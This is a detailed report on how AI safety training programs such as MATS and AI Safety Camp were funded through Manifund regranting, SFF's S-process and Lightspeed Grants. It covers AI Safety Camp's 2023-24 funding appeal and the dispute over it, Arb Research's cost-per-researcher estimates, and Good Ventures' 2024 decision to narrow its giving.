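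To expand its regranting, Manifund asked donors for $5 million in *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for the next cycle. It argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants would be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Its main example was a 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with another organisation and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund valued its early stake at $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget up to then. This valuation treats a later funder's enthusiasm as a measure of the good done, and Manifund chose the example after seeing how the grants had turned out. The example is reasonable evidence that regrantors can spot a promising group early, but it doesn't show how their typical grant performed.

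### The S-process and Lightspeed Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses its grants through the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. As SFF describes it, the funders in each round agree on six recommenders, who read the applications. Each estimates how much good different sums would do at each organisation. Each funder decides how far to follow each recommender, and software turns these judgements into a proposed set of grants. The group discusses the results, and people can change their inputs before the funders settle the final sums.

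The software's main purpose is to prevent donors from paying for the same thing twice. Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each, and both would give the first $60,000 to the same training course. If they acted separately, the course would receive $120,000, twice what either thought it should have. The software instead charges each evaluator $30,000 for the course and returns the other $30,000, which goes to the next project on that evaluator's list. If both evaluators chose that project too, the software splits the cost again. It repeats these steps until there is almost nothing left to return.

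This also helps with the opposite problem, which Habryka calls donor chicken. Two donors like a program, but each waits to see whether the other will pay for it, which keeps the organisers waiting too. Under the S-process, neither donor loses by naming the program first, because they share the cost if both want it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. An unusual training program can therefore win a grant even if most recommenders are indifferent to it. In 2024 SFF added a simulated recommender whose preferences were the average of the real ones, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This probably helped projects with moderate support from many recommenders.

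Many small programs could not easily use the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, SFF made grants to existing charities and referred projects without an institutional home to a sister organisation. Applicants who could not wait for the next round could ask for a "speculation grant" from someone who had a budget and could decide quickly and alone.

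Lightspeed Grants was meant to remove these obstacles. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran it with about five evaluators, and Tallinn was the main funder. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million, including from individuals and from projects not backed by a charity. Lightcone expected the form to take an hour or two, and aimed to answer applicants within 60 days, or within 14 if they had an urgent reason. Its examples of model grants included the LTFF's 2022 grant to MATS.

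Lightspeed planned to distribute $5 million but recommended nearly twice as much. The $21.29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for its second round of 2023 included $9.62 million in Lightspeed grants. Habryka said extra money had arrived late and allowed the evaluators to reverse some rejections. One reader complained that decisions took much longer than expected but thought Lightspeed had communicated far better than the LTFF. Habryka replied that applicants had heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and that the main decisions were at most a week or two late.

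Lightcone never held a second round. The first was meant to let donors besides Tallinn use the same evaluators and applications, but Habryka said the more immediate benefit was that Tallinn's own giving became more varied. He said a shortage of operating money was one of the main reasons Lightcone stopped. The evaluators had received $20,000 each, and the round had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He estimated that Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running rounds. After a six-month delay, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would fund only work on LessWrong. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward for Lightcone to distribute millions of dollars.

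Habryka added that people at or close to Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from working on SFF and Lightspeed, mostly in casual conversation. He didn't think it was unreasonable for Open Philanthropy to leave these projects to Tallinn. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, replied that he was sorry if its staff had dissuaded Habryka from finding other donors, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He was responding to Habryka's description, so his apology does not independently confirm what the staff had said.

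Habryka also came to think that SFF was too cautious, and too particular about which kinds of grant it allowed, for the S-process to reach its potential. He said this to Manifund co-founder Austin Chen in a podcast conversation, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. *Closing the LTFF*, an announcement by the Centre for Effective Altruism, credits the S-process with distributing more than $100 million, and Lightcone Commons adopted it in 2026.

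### What training programs raised on Manifund

Training made up a modest part of what Manifund funded, and MATS, the best-known program, raised the most. It received $190,000 in 2023 from two regrantors and six other donors. This was about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy recommended to one of the organisations behind MATS's winter cohort that year, so it usefully supplemented the main grant but could not have replaced it.

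Tristan Hume, a regrantor who worked at Anthropic, gave $150,000 of the money. He had visited MATS and been impressed by the people he met. He also mentioned Marius Hobbhahn, whose research during the fellowship had informed an Anthropic team's strategy, and who later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The other regrantor, Evan Hubinger, also worked at Anthropic. Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's website, saw their grants as a sign that they were willing to pay for the talent MATS brought to their company and field. They knew the program's graduates well, which makes their opinion valuable, but their employer also stood to benefit from the grants.

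A larger sum went to people already in the fellowship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had resigned from the Future Fund the previous November, gave $400,000 for computing and other research costs on projects that Ethan Perez was mentoring. Perez had contacted him to say that a lack of computing power was holding up the work. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000, then another $200,000 two months later, after seeing progress and learning that the team still needed money. He thought much of the benefit might be training, because the MATS scholars on the projects were probably quite junior. The two grants together matched the largest budget any regrantor had at the start of the program.

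Regrantors could also create a small program. Joel Becker and Renan Araujo invited nine people with ties to China to apply for the Aurora Scholarship. Each award was to be $2,400 to $4,800 for a research project on AI safety or governance, so nine awards would have cost at most $43,200. One applicant, recommended by a source the two trusted, received $3,000 to write an explanation of China's national cybersecurity response centre. Manifund said this kind of initiative was part of why it had started regranting.

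Programs received further grants in the 2025 cycle. The largest giver usually supplied most or all of the money.

| Program | Date | Money from regrantors | Largest giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | June 2025 | $70,000 | Neel Nanda, $60,000 |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | October 2025 | $15,000 | Richard Ngo, $15,000 |
| PIBBSS | December 2025 | $25,000 | Gavin Leech, $25,000 |

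The blogging fellowship was for people who wanted to write about AI, so it led less directly to safety research. Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, thought it lacked funding because it fell into a gap between existing funders, rather than because they had reviewed it and found a problem. He took this as a reason to give. All the money the fellowship raised on the site came from regrants.

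PIBBSS, already well established, asked for money for its programs in general or for particular parts of them. The $25,000 was about a quarter of its March 2024 LTFF grant.

Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, became a regrantor soon after the 2023 launch. He later funded TARA, a training program in Australia, explaining that MATS had accepted about 12 Australians and that they had done well. He also thought well of the organiser's work, and noted that Australians could get visas for Britain and the United States relatively easily. He judged TARA partly as a source of people for research centres abroad, which donors without his experience at MATS would have found hard to assess.

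Most public requests were less successful. Manifund received 150 proposals through its open call in 2023 but paid only 54 grants that year, including some that regrantors had initiated. At least 96 proposals therefore ended the year without a grant. Some will have missed their minimum funding, while others may have failed Manifund's screening or still been open. Manifund's staff thought many seemed unlikely to do much good or were a poor fit for the site. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that good programs went unfunded, but it does show how uncertain a public request was for organisers.

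### Speed, publicity and dependence on a few people

Manifund's greatest advantage was that one person could decide on a grant. When it launched, Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. In 2025 it told donors that it could move money from a regrantor's recommendation to the recipient's bank account in under a week. The LTFF's average was about two months in September 2023.

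The comparison makes Manifund look faster than it was, because its times were counted only from when a regrantor became interested. A program that no regrantor knew could post a request and receive no offer by the deadline. Regrantors also seemed to prefer projects they had found themselves, which favoured organisers who already knew one of the 10 or 20 people with budgets.

A public request could attract donors the organisers had never met. Kidd told Manifund that someone had contacted him about funding MATS after seeing its page. A regrantor's support could also persuade other regrantors. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* gives the example of Timaeus, where Hubinger's endorsement brought in two more. But individual donors gave little compared with what a program needed. In 2023 they gave $95,000 in total, an average of about $2,400 each, and a single $25,000 gift to one researcher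 made up more than a quarter of that total.

Publicity also had drawbacks, because organisers had to explain their plans and finances where future donors, applicants and critics could read them. Kidd asked one applicant how much money the project had, how long it would last and where else the applicant had applied. These questions are sensible but harder to answer in public when a program is nearly out of money. One early reader worried more about individuals and thought grants for medical expenses should be private. Chen preferred to publish almost everything, and Manifund referred sensitive cases to other funders.

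Some readers questioned who received the budgets. One objected that Chen's wife, Weinberg, had $50,000 to give away but no track record in grantmaking. Chen answered that he and Weinberg needed real budgets to understand how their own site worked, and invited readers to judge her grants. The reader then found the arrangement more acceptable, though still a little strange. Because the grants and the reasons for them were public, outsiders could debate such cases much more easily than they could a private committee's decisions.

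Regrantors' small budgets made fundraising harder for program organisers. A program seeking $100,000 from regrantors with $50,000 each would probably need four or five of them, because most would want to keep some money for other projects. Regrantors with larger budgets could have met the whole request, but in 2023 they tended to be too busy. Most of their money looked likely to go unspent until the last weeks of the year, when a rush of recommendations exceeded what Manifund had left. Manifund had to turn down two grants that it would have approved at another time, and apologised to the intended recipients.

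Even successful programs could not count on the same support again. Hume provided 79% of the money MATS raised on Manifund in 2023, but he was not among the six regrantors Manifund named for 2024. In 2025 Ngo gave $100,000 of the $135,000 that Apart Research raised there, or about 74%. An organiser with one such supporter can start a cohort quickly, but must find another if that person loses interest, leaves the regranting program or spends the budget elsewhere.

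Manifund did not intend to provide this kind of continuing support. It told regrantors in 2025 that Open Philanthropy and other large funders should already know about organisations that had raised more than $1 million. It was less excited by Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to the people he mentored there, who had less money and were harder for other donors to find. It thought yearly budgets were better left to Open Philanthropy and SFF, which were slower but had far more to give. This made Manifund most useful for funding a program's first cohort or filling an urgent gap, and much less useful for paying salaries between cohorts.

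Manifund's finances were also fragile. In 2023 it had one full-time employee and one working about half-time, and had failed to win support from Open Philanthropy. Lightspeed also refused its request for regranting money. Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs, which comes to at most $100,000 a year on $2 million of regrants.

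## AI Safety Camp's appeal in the winter of 2023–24

AI Safety Camp turned to Manifund to fill an urgent funding gap. By December 2023 the camp had been running for more than five years, and its two remaining organisers were working without pay. They asked the public for money that month and again, more urgently, in January 2024. Former participants and sceptics then argued over why the camp's usual funders had stopped supporting it and whether they were right to stop.

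### How the camp ran out of money

Linda Linsefors started the camp, which first met in 2018, and Remmelt Ellen was a co-founder. Over eight editions, 251 participants worked in 74 teams. Ellen later recalled that in some years the organisers had to get by on very little money, while in others a large grant or a run of donations arrived suddenly.

Some of the camp's grants had come from FTX money. According to the organisers' December request, *Funding case AI Safety Camp* (2023), they froze $255,000 after FTX collapsed, in case its estate demanded the money back. The request also states that in June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. At the stated salary of $7,000 a month, that would be $252,000, so the two statements may well describe the same money.

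The operations coordinator had to leave. Ellen and Linsefors decided to run one more edition, the ninth, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but it was earmarked for participants' stipends, so they could not use it to pay themselves.

The frozen $255,000 was more than four times the cost of the cheapest version of the camp. The organisers avoided a debt they might have been unable to pay by setting the money aside, but they then had to raise new funds in a year when most other programs were also fundraising.

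### Two budgets and a minimum of $28,000

The December request set out two versions of the next camp, both online.

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' salaries | $56,000 (two people, four months) | $126,000 (three people, six months) |
| Software and similar costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stipends | none | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

In the budget version, the organisers would do the minimum needed to start the program. They would not support the teams once projects were under way, and would have no time to evaluate or improve the camp. The normal version added a third organiser and more paid hours for each organiser. Its stipends were $1,500 for each of 40 research leads and $1,000 for each of 125 team members, headcounts the organisers had guessed from the growth they expected. Stipends made up 59% of the normal budget, which would have been $128,000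 without them.

A month later the organisers had raised very little. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), posted on 24 January, Ellen and Linsefors reported a private gift of €5,000 and pledges of $7,000 from five donors on Manifund. The pledges would lapse unless another $21,000 brought the total to the $28,000 minimum. The organisers would not run a tenth edition without funding because their savings were running out, and they warned that a program is hard to restart once its organisers have moved on.

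The $28,000 minimum would pay two people for two months. Ellen and Linsefors thought this might let them help research leads get started over the first two and a half months, after which the leads would continue on their own. Linsefors added in the discussion that if the camp raised only the minimum, she would try to run something like a next edition and then probably quit. The low minimum made it more likely that the organisers would receive the pledges, but it was less than half the cost of even the budget version.

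The ninth edition had just begun, with 130 participants in 26 projects, according to the appeal. Ellen later called it a 150-participant edition, and a total of 159 has also appeared. The figures probably differ because some include the research leads. The evaluators the camp had hired gave 130 as the number of participants excluding leads. Adding one lead for each of the 26 projects gives 156, close to Ellen's figure, and adding one for each of the 29 projects that originally opened for applications gives 159.

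### Habryka's assessment

In their request, the organisers gave donors an explanation for the refusals. They wrote that one evaluator, whom they did not name, had considered the camp for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in the last round but had been too busy to do it properly. By their account, he guessed that he was not very interested in most of the proposed projects, or in the part of the camp devoted to restricting AI development. The evaluator was almost certainly Oliver Habryka, because Ellen quoted the same reply when Habryka explained his reasoning in public.

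This makes the refusals less independent than they seem. Habryka evaluated applications for the LTFF, had helped develop SFF's selection process and was running Lightspeed Grants that year. He could not have blocked the camp at SFF by himself, because each round has several recommenders. But if the camp failed to interest him, it lost a possible supporter at each of these funders.

In his public comment, Habryka wrote that he had judged the camp mostly by its research leads and their teams, and that almost none of the leads or their research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but decided there were too few and recommended against a grant. He thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but the leads seemed to him much worse than in past years, so he would not rely on the record of editions before 2022.

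Habryka thought he had assessed the 2023 online camp. The LTFF paid $72,500 in stipends for that year's participants, so either he was remembering the application for the ninth edition or the fund paid the stipends despite his doubts.

His reasoning depends on how much a project's quality matters to the people learning from it. In the camp's earlier years, the organisers reviewed team applications themselves and often struggled to tell who would suit a specialised project. Under the newer format, anyone can propose a project, and the organisers help with the plan. The research lead writes the application questions and interviews possible teammates. This spares the organisers the most time-consuming part of their work and lets the camp grow without established mentors, but makes it depend much more on the research leads.

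Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan and no large risk of harm, provided the lead had thought about how the work could reduce the danger from AI. She did not try to pick the most promising research, because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, so people should follow their own ideas. She argued that participants were adults who could read the plan and decide whether to join. A grantmaker who scores projects one by one will usually dislike a collection chosen this way, even if the participants learn a lot.

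The organisers accepted part of the criticism. For the ninth edition they had rejected about a third of the proposals for restricting AI and a fifth of the others, and they listed weak selection among the ways the camp might fail. As volunteers, they had settled for good-enough choices. Linsefors wrote that with more staff the organisers could help the leads improve their projects. A shortage of money may therefore have lowered the quality of the projects funders were judging, although Habryka doubted the leads themselves as well as their plans.

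Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research who had taken part in the sixth edition, looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and found them no worse on average than those of his own year. This surprised him because his year's projects had come from established mentors. Ellen did not think quality had peaked early either, and later named the third edition, held while he was burnt out, as one of the weakest.

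The camp's former projects had done better with funders than the camp itself. By the camp's own count, they had received $613,000 in later grants, $529,000 (86%) of it from SFF and the LTFF. One SFF grant of $170,000 funded work on whether general AI could be kept safe at all, a subject on which Ellen and the camp's critics strongly disagreed.

Another project, on policy for high-risk AI, began at the eighth edition in 2023 and had raised only $10,000 when the organisers made their appeal. A later request, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, lists a further $184,000 from SFF and $200,000 each from Open Philanthropy and another AI safety funder, AISTOF. At least one team from the years that Habryka doubted therefore later won support from large funders. One success among dozens of projects is weak evidence about the rest, but the camp's defenders were arguing that a few successes can justify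 a program's cost.

### Open Philanthropy

A reader asked why Open Philanthropy was not funding such a well-known program. Ellen replied that the camp had never sent Open Philanthropy a full application. Early in 2023 the organisers had sent a brief one asking it to replace their FTX money, and it had declined. Ellen knew of at least one other training organisation that had received the same answer. Open Philanthropy's grant programs supported individuals early in their careers, university courses, and projects that selected highly talented young people. The camp had no university backing and did not select heavily for talent.

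He gave two further reasons. He had heard that another organisation had to adopt research topics favoured by Open Philanthropy's staff to win a grant, which he and Linsefors would not do. He had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting the companies that build advanced AI. He stood by the criticism but admitted it had been "quite in your face" and that the staff might not have liked it.

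Only the camp's side of this is public. The story about the other organisation is second-hand, and Ellen was guessing at the effect of his criticism. His account does establish that Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the camp's full case and rejected it. Linsefors was preparing an application to one of Open Philanthropy's newer calls, for projects that would bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks.

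Thomas Kwa, a researcher who wrote the longest critical reply to the appeal, estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining the camp in its current form. The refusals were weaker evidence of this than refusals by several informed funders would usually be, because one of the main funders had received only a brief request and much of what is known about the others' refusals comes from one busy evaluator. Bushnaq said he had not been impressed by the field's grantmakers in general and would not read much into their refusal.

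### Publications

Kwa had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, and wanted evidence that it still was. Only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021. One had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other in a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He counted 52 participants in the previous edition and thought this was a poor rate of publication.

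Bushnaq pointed out that the camp had listed only eight papers: six from 2018 to 2021, or 1.5 a year, and two from 2022 and 2023, or one a year. With so few papers, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the later teams had had less time to publish. Kwa's colleagues believed the earlier camps were good, but those camps had produced hardly more papers a year than the later ones.

Linsefors and Ellen thought papers were the wrong measure, because most of the camp's value came from what participants learned. The camp's list covered only work done in camp projects, not alumni's later research. Ellen counted about 50 outputs from past camps, including posts on research forums. He agreed that it would be worrying if later editions led to fewer papers, grants and jobs for their size, and invited readers to check.

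Kwa still valued peer review as a basic check that work is new and clearly explained. He compared one camp project with his own research on a related subject and judged the camp's work slightly worse and smaller in volume, although by his estimate the team had spent 24 person-weeks on it and he had spent nine. A team member put the team's figure at 12 to 15 and said they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. This is a good defence for a training program, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess except what happens to participants later.

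### Competition from MATS

Kwa argued that MATS had improved steadily and become more prestigious than the camp, and that other selective programs and company residencies had opened too. In Kwa's view, the camp could no longer expect to attract the best people and might be using mentors' time less efficiently.

Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average than those at MATS, and said this was deliberate. She doubted that only the top people matter, and thought it plainly false that selective programs never reject anyone worth training. Both would have to be true for programs like MATS to be the only ones worth running. Some people had attended the camp first and MATS later, so the camp had sometimes helped people before a selective program recognised them. Others could not leave a job or a degree for a full-time fellowship. The camp also used few of the scarce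 well-known mentors, because most of its research leads were people MATS would not have asked to mentor.

The admission figures fit this description. The camp received 222 applications to join its 2024 teams, and 130 people took part, equal to 59% of the number of applications. MATS accepted about 15% of its applicants, according to Ryan Kidd. Applications to the camp had been steady, with 229 for 2022 and 219 for 2023, so the growth of MATS had not visibly reduced demand. These figures do not show whether the strongest applicants had gone elsewhere.

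Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo who had attended both programs, found MATS more useful but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. A reader multiplied the camp's estimated cost per new researcher by 50 and got $600,000 to $1.5 million for MATS. Linsefors thought Hobbhahn had meant the cost per participant. She estimated this at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed about $50,000 for MATS, which would make MATS 17 to 83 times as expensive. Neither program would turn most of its participants into researchers, so the ratio of costs per participant does not show which program produces researchers more cheaply.

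Peter Barnett, another former participant, argued that at this price the camp was worth running even for someone who gave 80% weight to the view that only top talent matters and 20% to the case for casting a wider net. Another reader had at first found Kwa's criticism helpful, but decided after reading the replies that the comparison with MATS was not very useful, because a healthy field needs several introductory programs.

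### Ellen's views

The two organisers disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, could be kept safe. Ellen had come to believe it never could, and he accepted only projects that aimed to restrict AI development. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible but needed more time. They had divided the camp between them, with most of the projects in Linsefors's part, and each could accept projects without the other's approval.

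Kwa objected to Ellen's judgement. Ellen had repeatedly shared writings by an outside collaborator arguing that AGI could not be controlled. Kwa was 90% sure these were crankery, and cited Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who expected most scientists to think the same. Kwa doubted Ellen could tell good research from bad, which matters for someone who selects projects. He later added that he did not mean this as an attack on Ellen's character, and that Ellen might have contributed a good deal to the camp's past success.

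Ellen replied that readers were dismissing an argument they had not studied. The collaborator had received $170,000 from SFF and had spent six hours discussing the argument with another established researcher. Ellen also apologised for sharing some of the texts before they were polished enough to follow. The grant and the long conversation indicate that some informed people took the work seriously, but not that it is correct.

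Barnett worried more about the projects in Ellen's part of the camp. By his count, three of the four were about communication, politics or advocacy, and he feared that clumsy advocacy could make people who work on AI safety look careless or uninformed. He also thought newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's position was in the field. Ellen answered that he had limited each project carefully. The project on messages to the United States Congress, for example, would assess possible campaigns without running any. Ellen had hesitated over that project and allowed it on condition that its lead recruit people with experience in policy communication, which the lead did. Barnett remained fairly worried but thought the camp was probably good on balance.

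Two points weaken the objection as a case against funding the whole camp. Ellen had been posting similar material during Bushnaq's edition, which Bushnaq still called fantastic, and Linsefors wrote that Ellen had so far accepted no project that she would have rejected. But a donor who thought Ellen's influence was harmful could not fund Linsefors's projects without also supporting Ellen's position as organiser. One commenter on LessWrong would have considered filling the whole funding gap if Ellen's views had not changed, and guessed that it would be slightly better if the camp ended and someone else started a similar one.

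### What Arb Research measured

The organisers had hired Arb Research, a small research firm, to find out what became of participants. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote its assessment, focused on how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They expected this to be the camp's largest effect, because a few part-time months were unlikely to change an established researcher's productivity.

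A survey of participants from every edition of the camp drew replies from 24 of the 249 people who had attended. Four respondents, or 16.7%, said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so these shares are probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply, the share would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

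The 1.6% figure is a useful low estimate, but the true rate could be lower. The four respondents were judging what they would have done without the camp, which nobody can observe, and some may have given it too much credit. The assessment elsewhere mentions five such respondents, which would raise the figure to 2%.

For its second method, which did not depend on who chose to reply, Arb looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which were all online and old enough for later work to have appeared. Twenty-one of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, not counting papers from the camp project or its continuation. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

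Holton and Yagudin preferred this estimate to the survey's and settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. The range is narrow for the amount of data. Eight people out of 101 gives a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, which does not account for doubt about whether the camp caused the change. Everyone who applied was already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have published without the camp.

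Arb calculated the cost of each new researcher by dividing the camp's annual budget by the number of researchers it expected from 100 participants, not counting research leads. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. The 10% and 5% rows below are Arb's, and the other two apply the same calculation to its tracking result and its low case.

| Share of participants who become researchers | Cost of each with a $60,000 budget | Cost of each with a $300,000 budget |
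|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Arb's full range was therefore $6,000 to $60,000. The January appeal quoted only the middle figures, $12,000 to $30,000, as a preliminary result, repeating the range in Arb's own summary. These figures combine the smaller budget with the lower rate and the larger budget with the higher rate, so they are not a statistical range of likely costs. The appeal therefore did not show donors the case in which an expensive camp had a poor year.

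The $60,000 column also applies a success rate estimated from earlier camps to the budget version, in which teams receive no stipends or continuing support. If people are less likely to finish a project or stay in the field without that help, each new researcher would cost more. The calculation leaves out the unpaid time of participants and research leads.

The estimate is also of limited use in answering Habryka, who was willing to believe that the early camps had been good but doubted the editions after 2021. The people Arb tracked had attended by early 2022, before the camp adopted its research-lead format, so Habryka and Arb could both be right. Holton hoped to repeat the analysis on a recent, larger edition.

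### The value of a new researcher

Donors could learn little from even an accurate cost per researcher without some idea of what a researcher is worth. Arb did not assess the quality of anyone's work. It assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm, though Barnett's worry about advocacy called the second assumption into question. Kwa added that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so counting researchers can be misleading. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and said that a second report would include interviews with the most successful alumni.

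Credit for the camp's best-known alumni is hard to assign. Six people at Apollo, including both co-founders, had attended the camp, and Bushnaq thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without it. Hobbhahn said it had influenced his decision to go deeper into the field. But Tristan Hume also named Hobbhahn, among others, when explaining his grant to MATS. If both programs take full credit for Hobbhahn, a donor who adds up their results will count him twice. Kidd suggested judging each program by how well it prepared people for the next stage, but Linsefors thought real careers were too untidy to fit fixed stages.

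Arb also compared the camp with other ways to spend the money. Using the LTFF's records, it estimated that a year's grant to learn AI safety research cost $53,000 and a year of support for a working researcher about $80,000. Holton tentatively concluded that producing a new researcher through the camp was slightly better than funding a typical existing project. Kidd objected that this comparison was too simple, because new researchers need mentors and experienced project leads, who were scarcer than money.

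The conclusion also depends on who pays the newcomer after the training. The original donor gets years of research for the price of the training if a company or government pays, but if the newcomer returns to the same few charitable funders, the research is a further cost to them. Holton wrote that a funder short of money might do better to support established researchers. The LTFF had been short of money for most of 2023, and graduates of other programs were already waiting for grants, so it had reason to place a lower value on a new researcher than the one used in the assessment.

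In one exchange in the comments, modest changes in assumptions greatly lowered the estimate. A reader asked how the camp compared with other programs in a model that counts years of research, adjusted for quality. Holton supposed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and did ten good years of work, or 333 years per $1 million. A second reader replied that the model discounts future work by 20% a year, so ten years count as about four and a half, and that it gives engineers much less weight than scientists. Holton then assumed that half of the newcomers would be scientists, ignored the rest and arrived at about 75 years per $1 million. A three-year delay before they began would halve that again.

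### Who paid for the assessment

The camp paid Arb $10,000 from money it had raised separately. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were former participants and had friends among the people concerned. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, did the investigation, but Yagudin is a co-author, and he, Leech and the two organisers could comment before publication. The assessment uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher the camp had produced.

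Arb disclosed the directors' ties, and Ellen stated the fee in the comments. Ellen and Linsefors had asked for a neutral investigation, but he accepted that readers should still take the result "with a grain of salt". Linsefors pointed out that the camp was unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found. One reader was not reassured, arguing that a firm that depends on commissions has to consider future clients, and that people rarely publicly criticise those who pay them.

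The arrangement casts more doubt on judgement calls, such as which 8 of the 21 new authors had really changed direction, than on the counts, which another researcher could repeat. Linsefors also cited two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned. In Daniel Filan's survey of AI safety resources, the camp had ranked first for average usefulness. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors liked the program, but thought that what it was good for depended heavily on details. Neither evaluation covered the editions that the funders doubted most, partly because the ninth had barely begun.

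### How the tenth edition was paid for

The appeal worked, largely through small donors who knew the camp. Bushnaq was the private donor of the €5,000. A reader suggested that alumni could best judge the program and could perhaps close the gap themselves. Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked alumni and received some donations. Others gave through Manifund, and the request passed its $28,000 minimum. According to AI Safety Camp's page, Ellen told one donor, "We can now run the next edition".

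Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund because of the request itself and because people he trusted vouched for the organisers. He was especially pleased that the money came from many community members instead of one established funder. This also meant that the camp had survived without changing the mind of anyone who had declined to fund it.

After the ninth edition ended that spring, a reader said the organisers had raised barely enough for a budget version of the tenth. Ellen confirmed this and said that even a budget version was a stretch, because he and Linsefors had not been paid for running the ninth. He thought it reasonable that they receive back pay to rebuild their savings. According to the published figures, the budget version would have cost $58,000, excluding any back pay.

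By the middle of 2024 the organisers had found more money. Ellen reported that the camp could now cover the back pay and the organisers' salaries for the tenth edition. Some money remained for a trial organiser, who would help evaluate the growing number of proposals, and for stipends to participants from low-income countries. Other participants would not receive stipends. In December 2024, a month before the tenth edition's stipends were due, the organisers were still asking for money to fund them.

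## Good Ventures narrows its giving in June 2024

While AI Safety Camp was paying for its tenth edition largely with small donations, Good Ventures, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was choosing areas to stop funding. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, shared the decision on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024. Good Ventures expected its total giving to rise but wanted to focus it on fewer kinds of work.

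Two organisations that ran camps for talented young people received final grants in the following months. Open Philanthropy continued to support the larger AI safety fellowships and invited new programs to apply. The decision affected most training programs indirectly, and those effects are harder to measure.

### The announcement

Good Ventures planned to exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close a whole program or, by default, enter new causes in the near term. It had already notified the grantees immediately affected, and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

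Even a small percentage of Good Ventures' giving is a large sum. Oliver Habryka later put its giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, so 5% would be $30 million, or two and a half times what the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out in 2022. Many organisations in these fields had no other large donor, so a cut that was minor for Good Ventures could take away most of a grantee's income.

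Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It accepted that it was very likely passing up significant chances to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI safety.

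### Why the founders wanted fewer areas

Good Ventures had expanded quickly because its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, want to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. New areas took more time and energy from Good Ventures' leaders than they had planned for. They now wanted to focus on work they believed in more and had time to engage with.

Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work, or that it might hurt their reputations. Moskovitz replied in the discussion under Berger's post. He thought the areas were generally valuable in expectation, but said that funding them also took attention and political influence and caused stress, and that these limited him more than money did. He included damage to his reputation among these burdens, but objected when readers treated it as the whole explanation.

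His clearest example was insect welfare. It cost little, but after long thought he was still not convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He would have preferred someone who felt strongly about it to take over. For years he had deferred to others about small areas like this, and their number had kept growing.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and found that the public held him responsible too. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him. A reader suggested that Good Ventures could give an independent regrantor a large endowment and leave the decisions to it. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team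 had told him that critics would not accept the distinction between his decisions and the regrantor's. The same objection applies to funding small training programs through an intermediary such as the LTFF or Manifund, one of the few practical ways for a very large donor to reach them.

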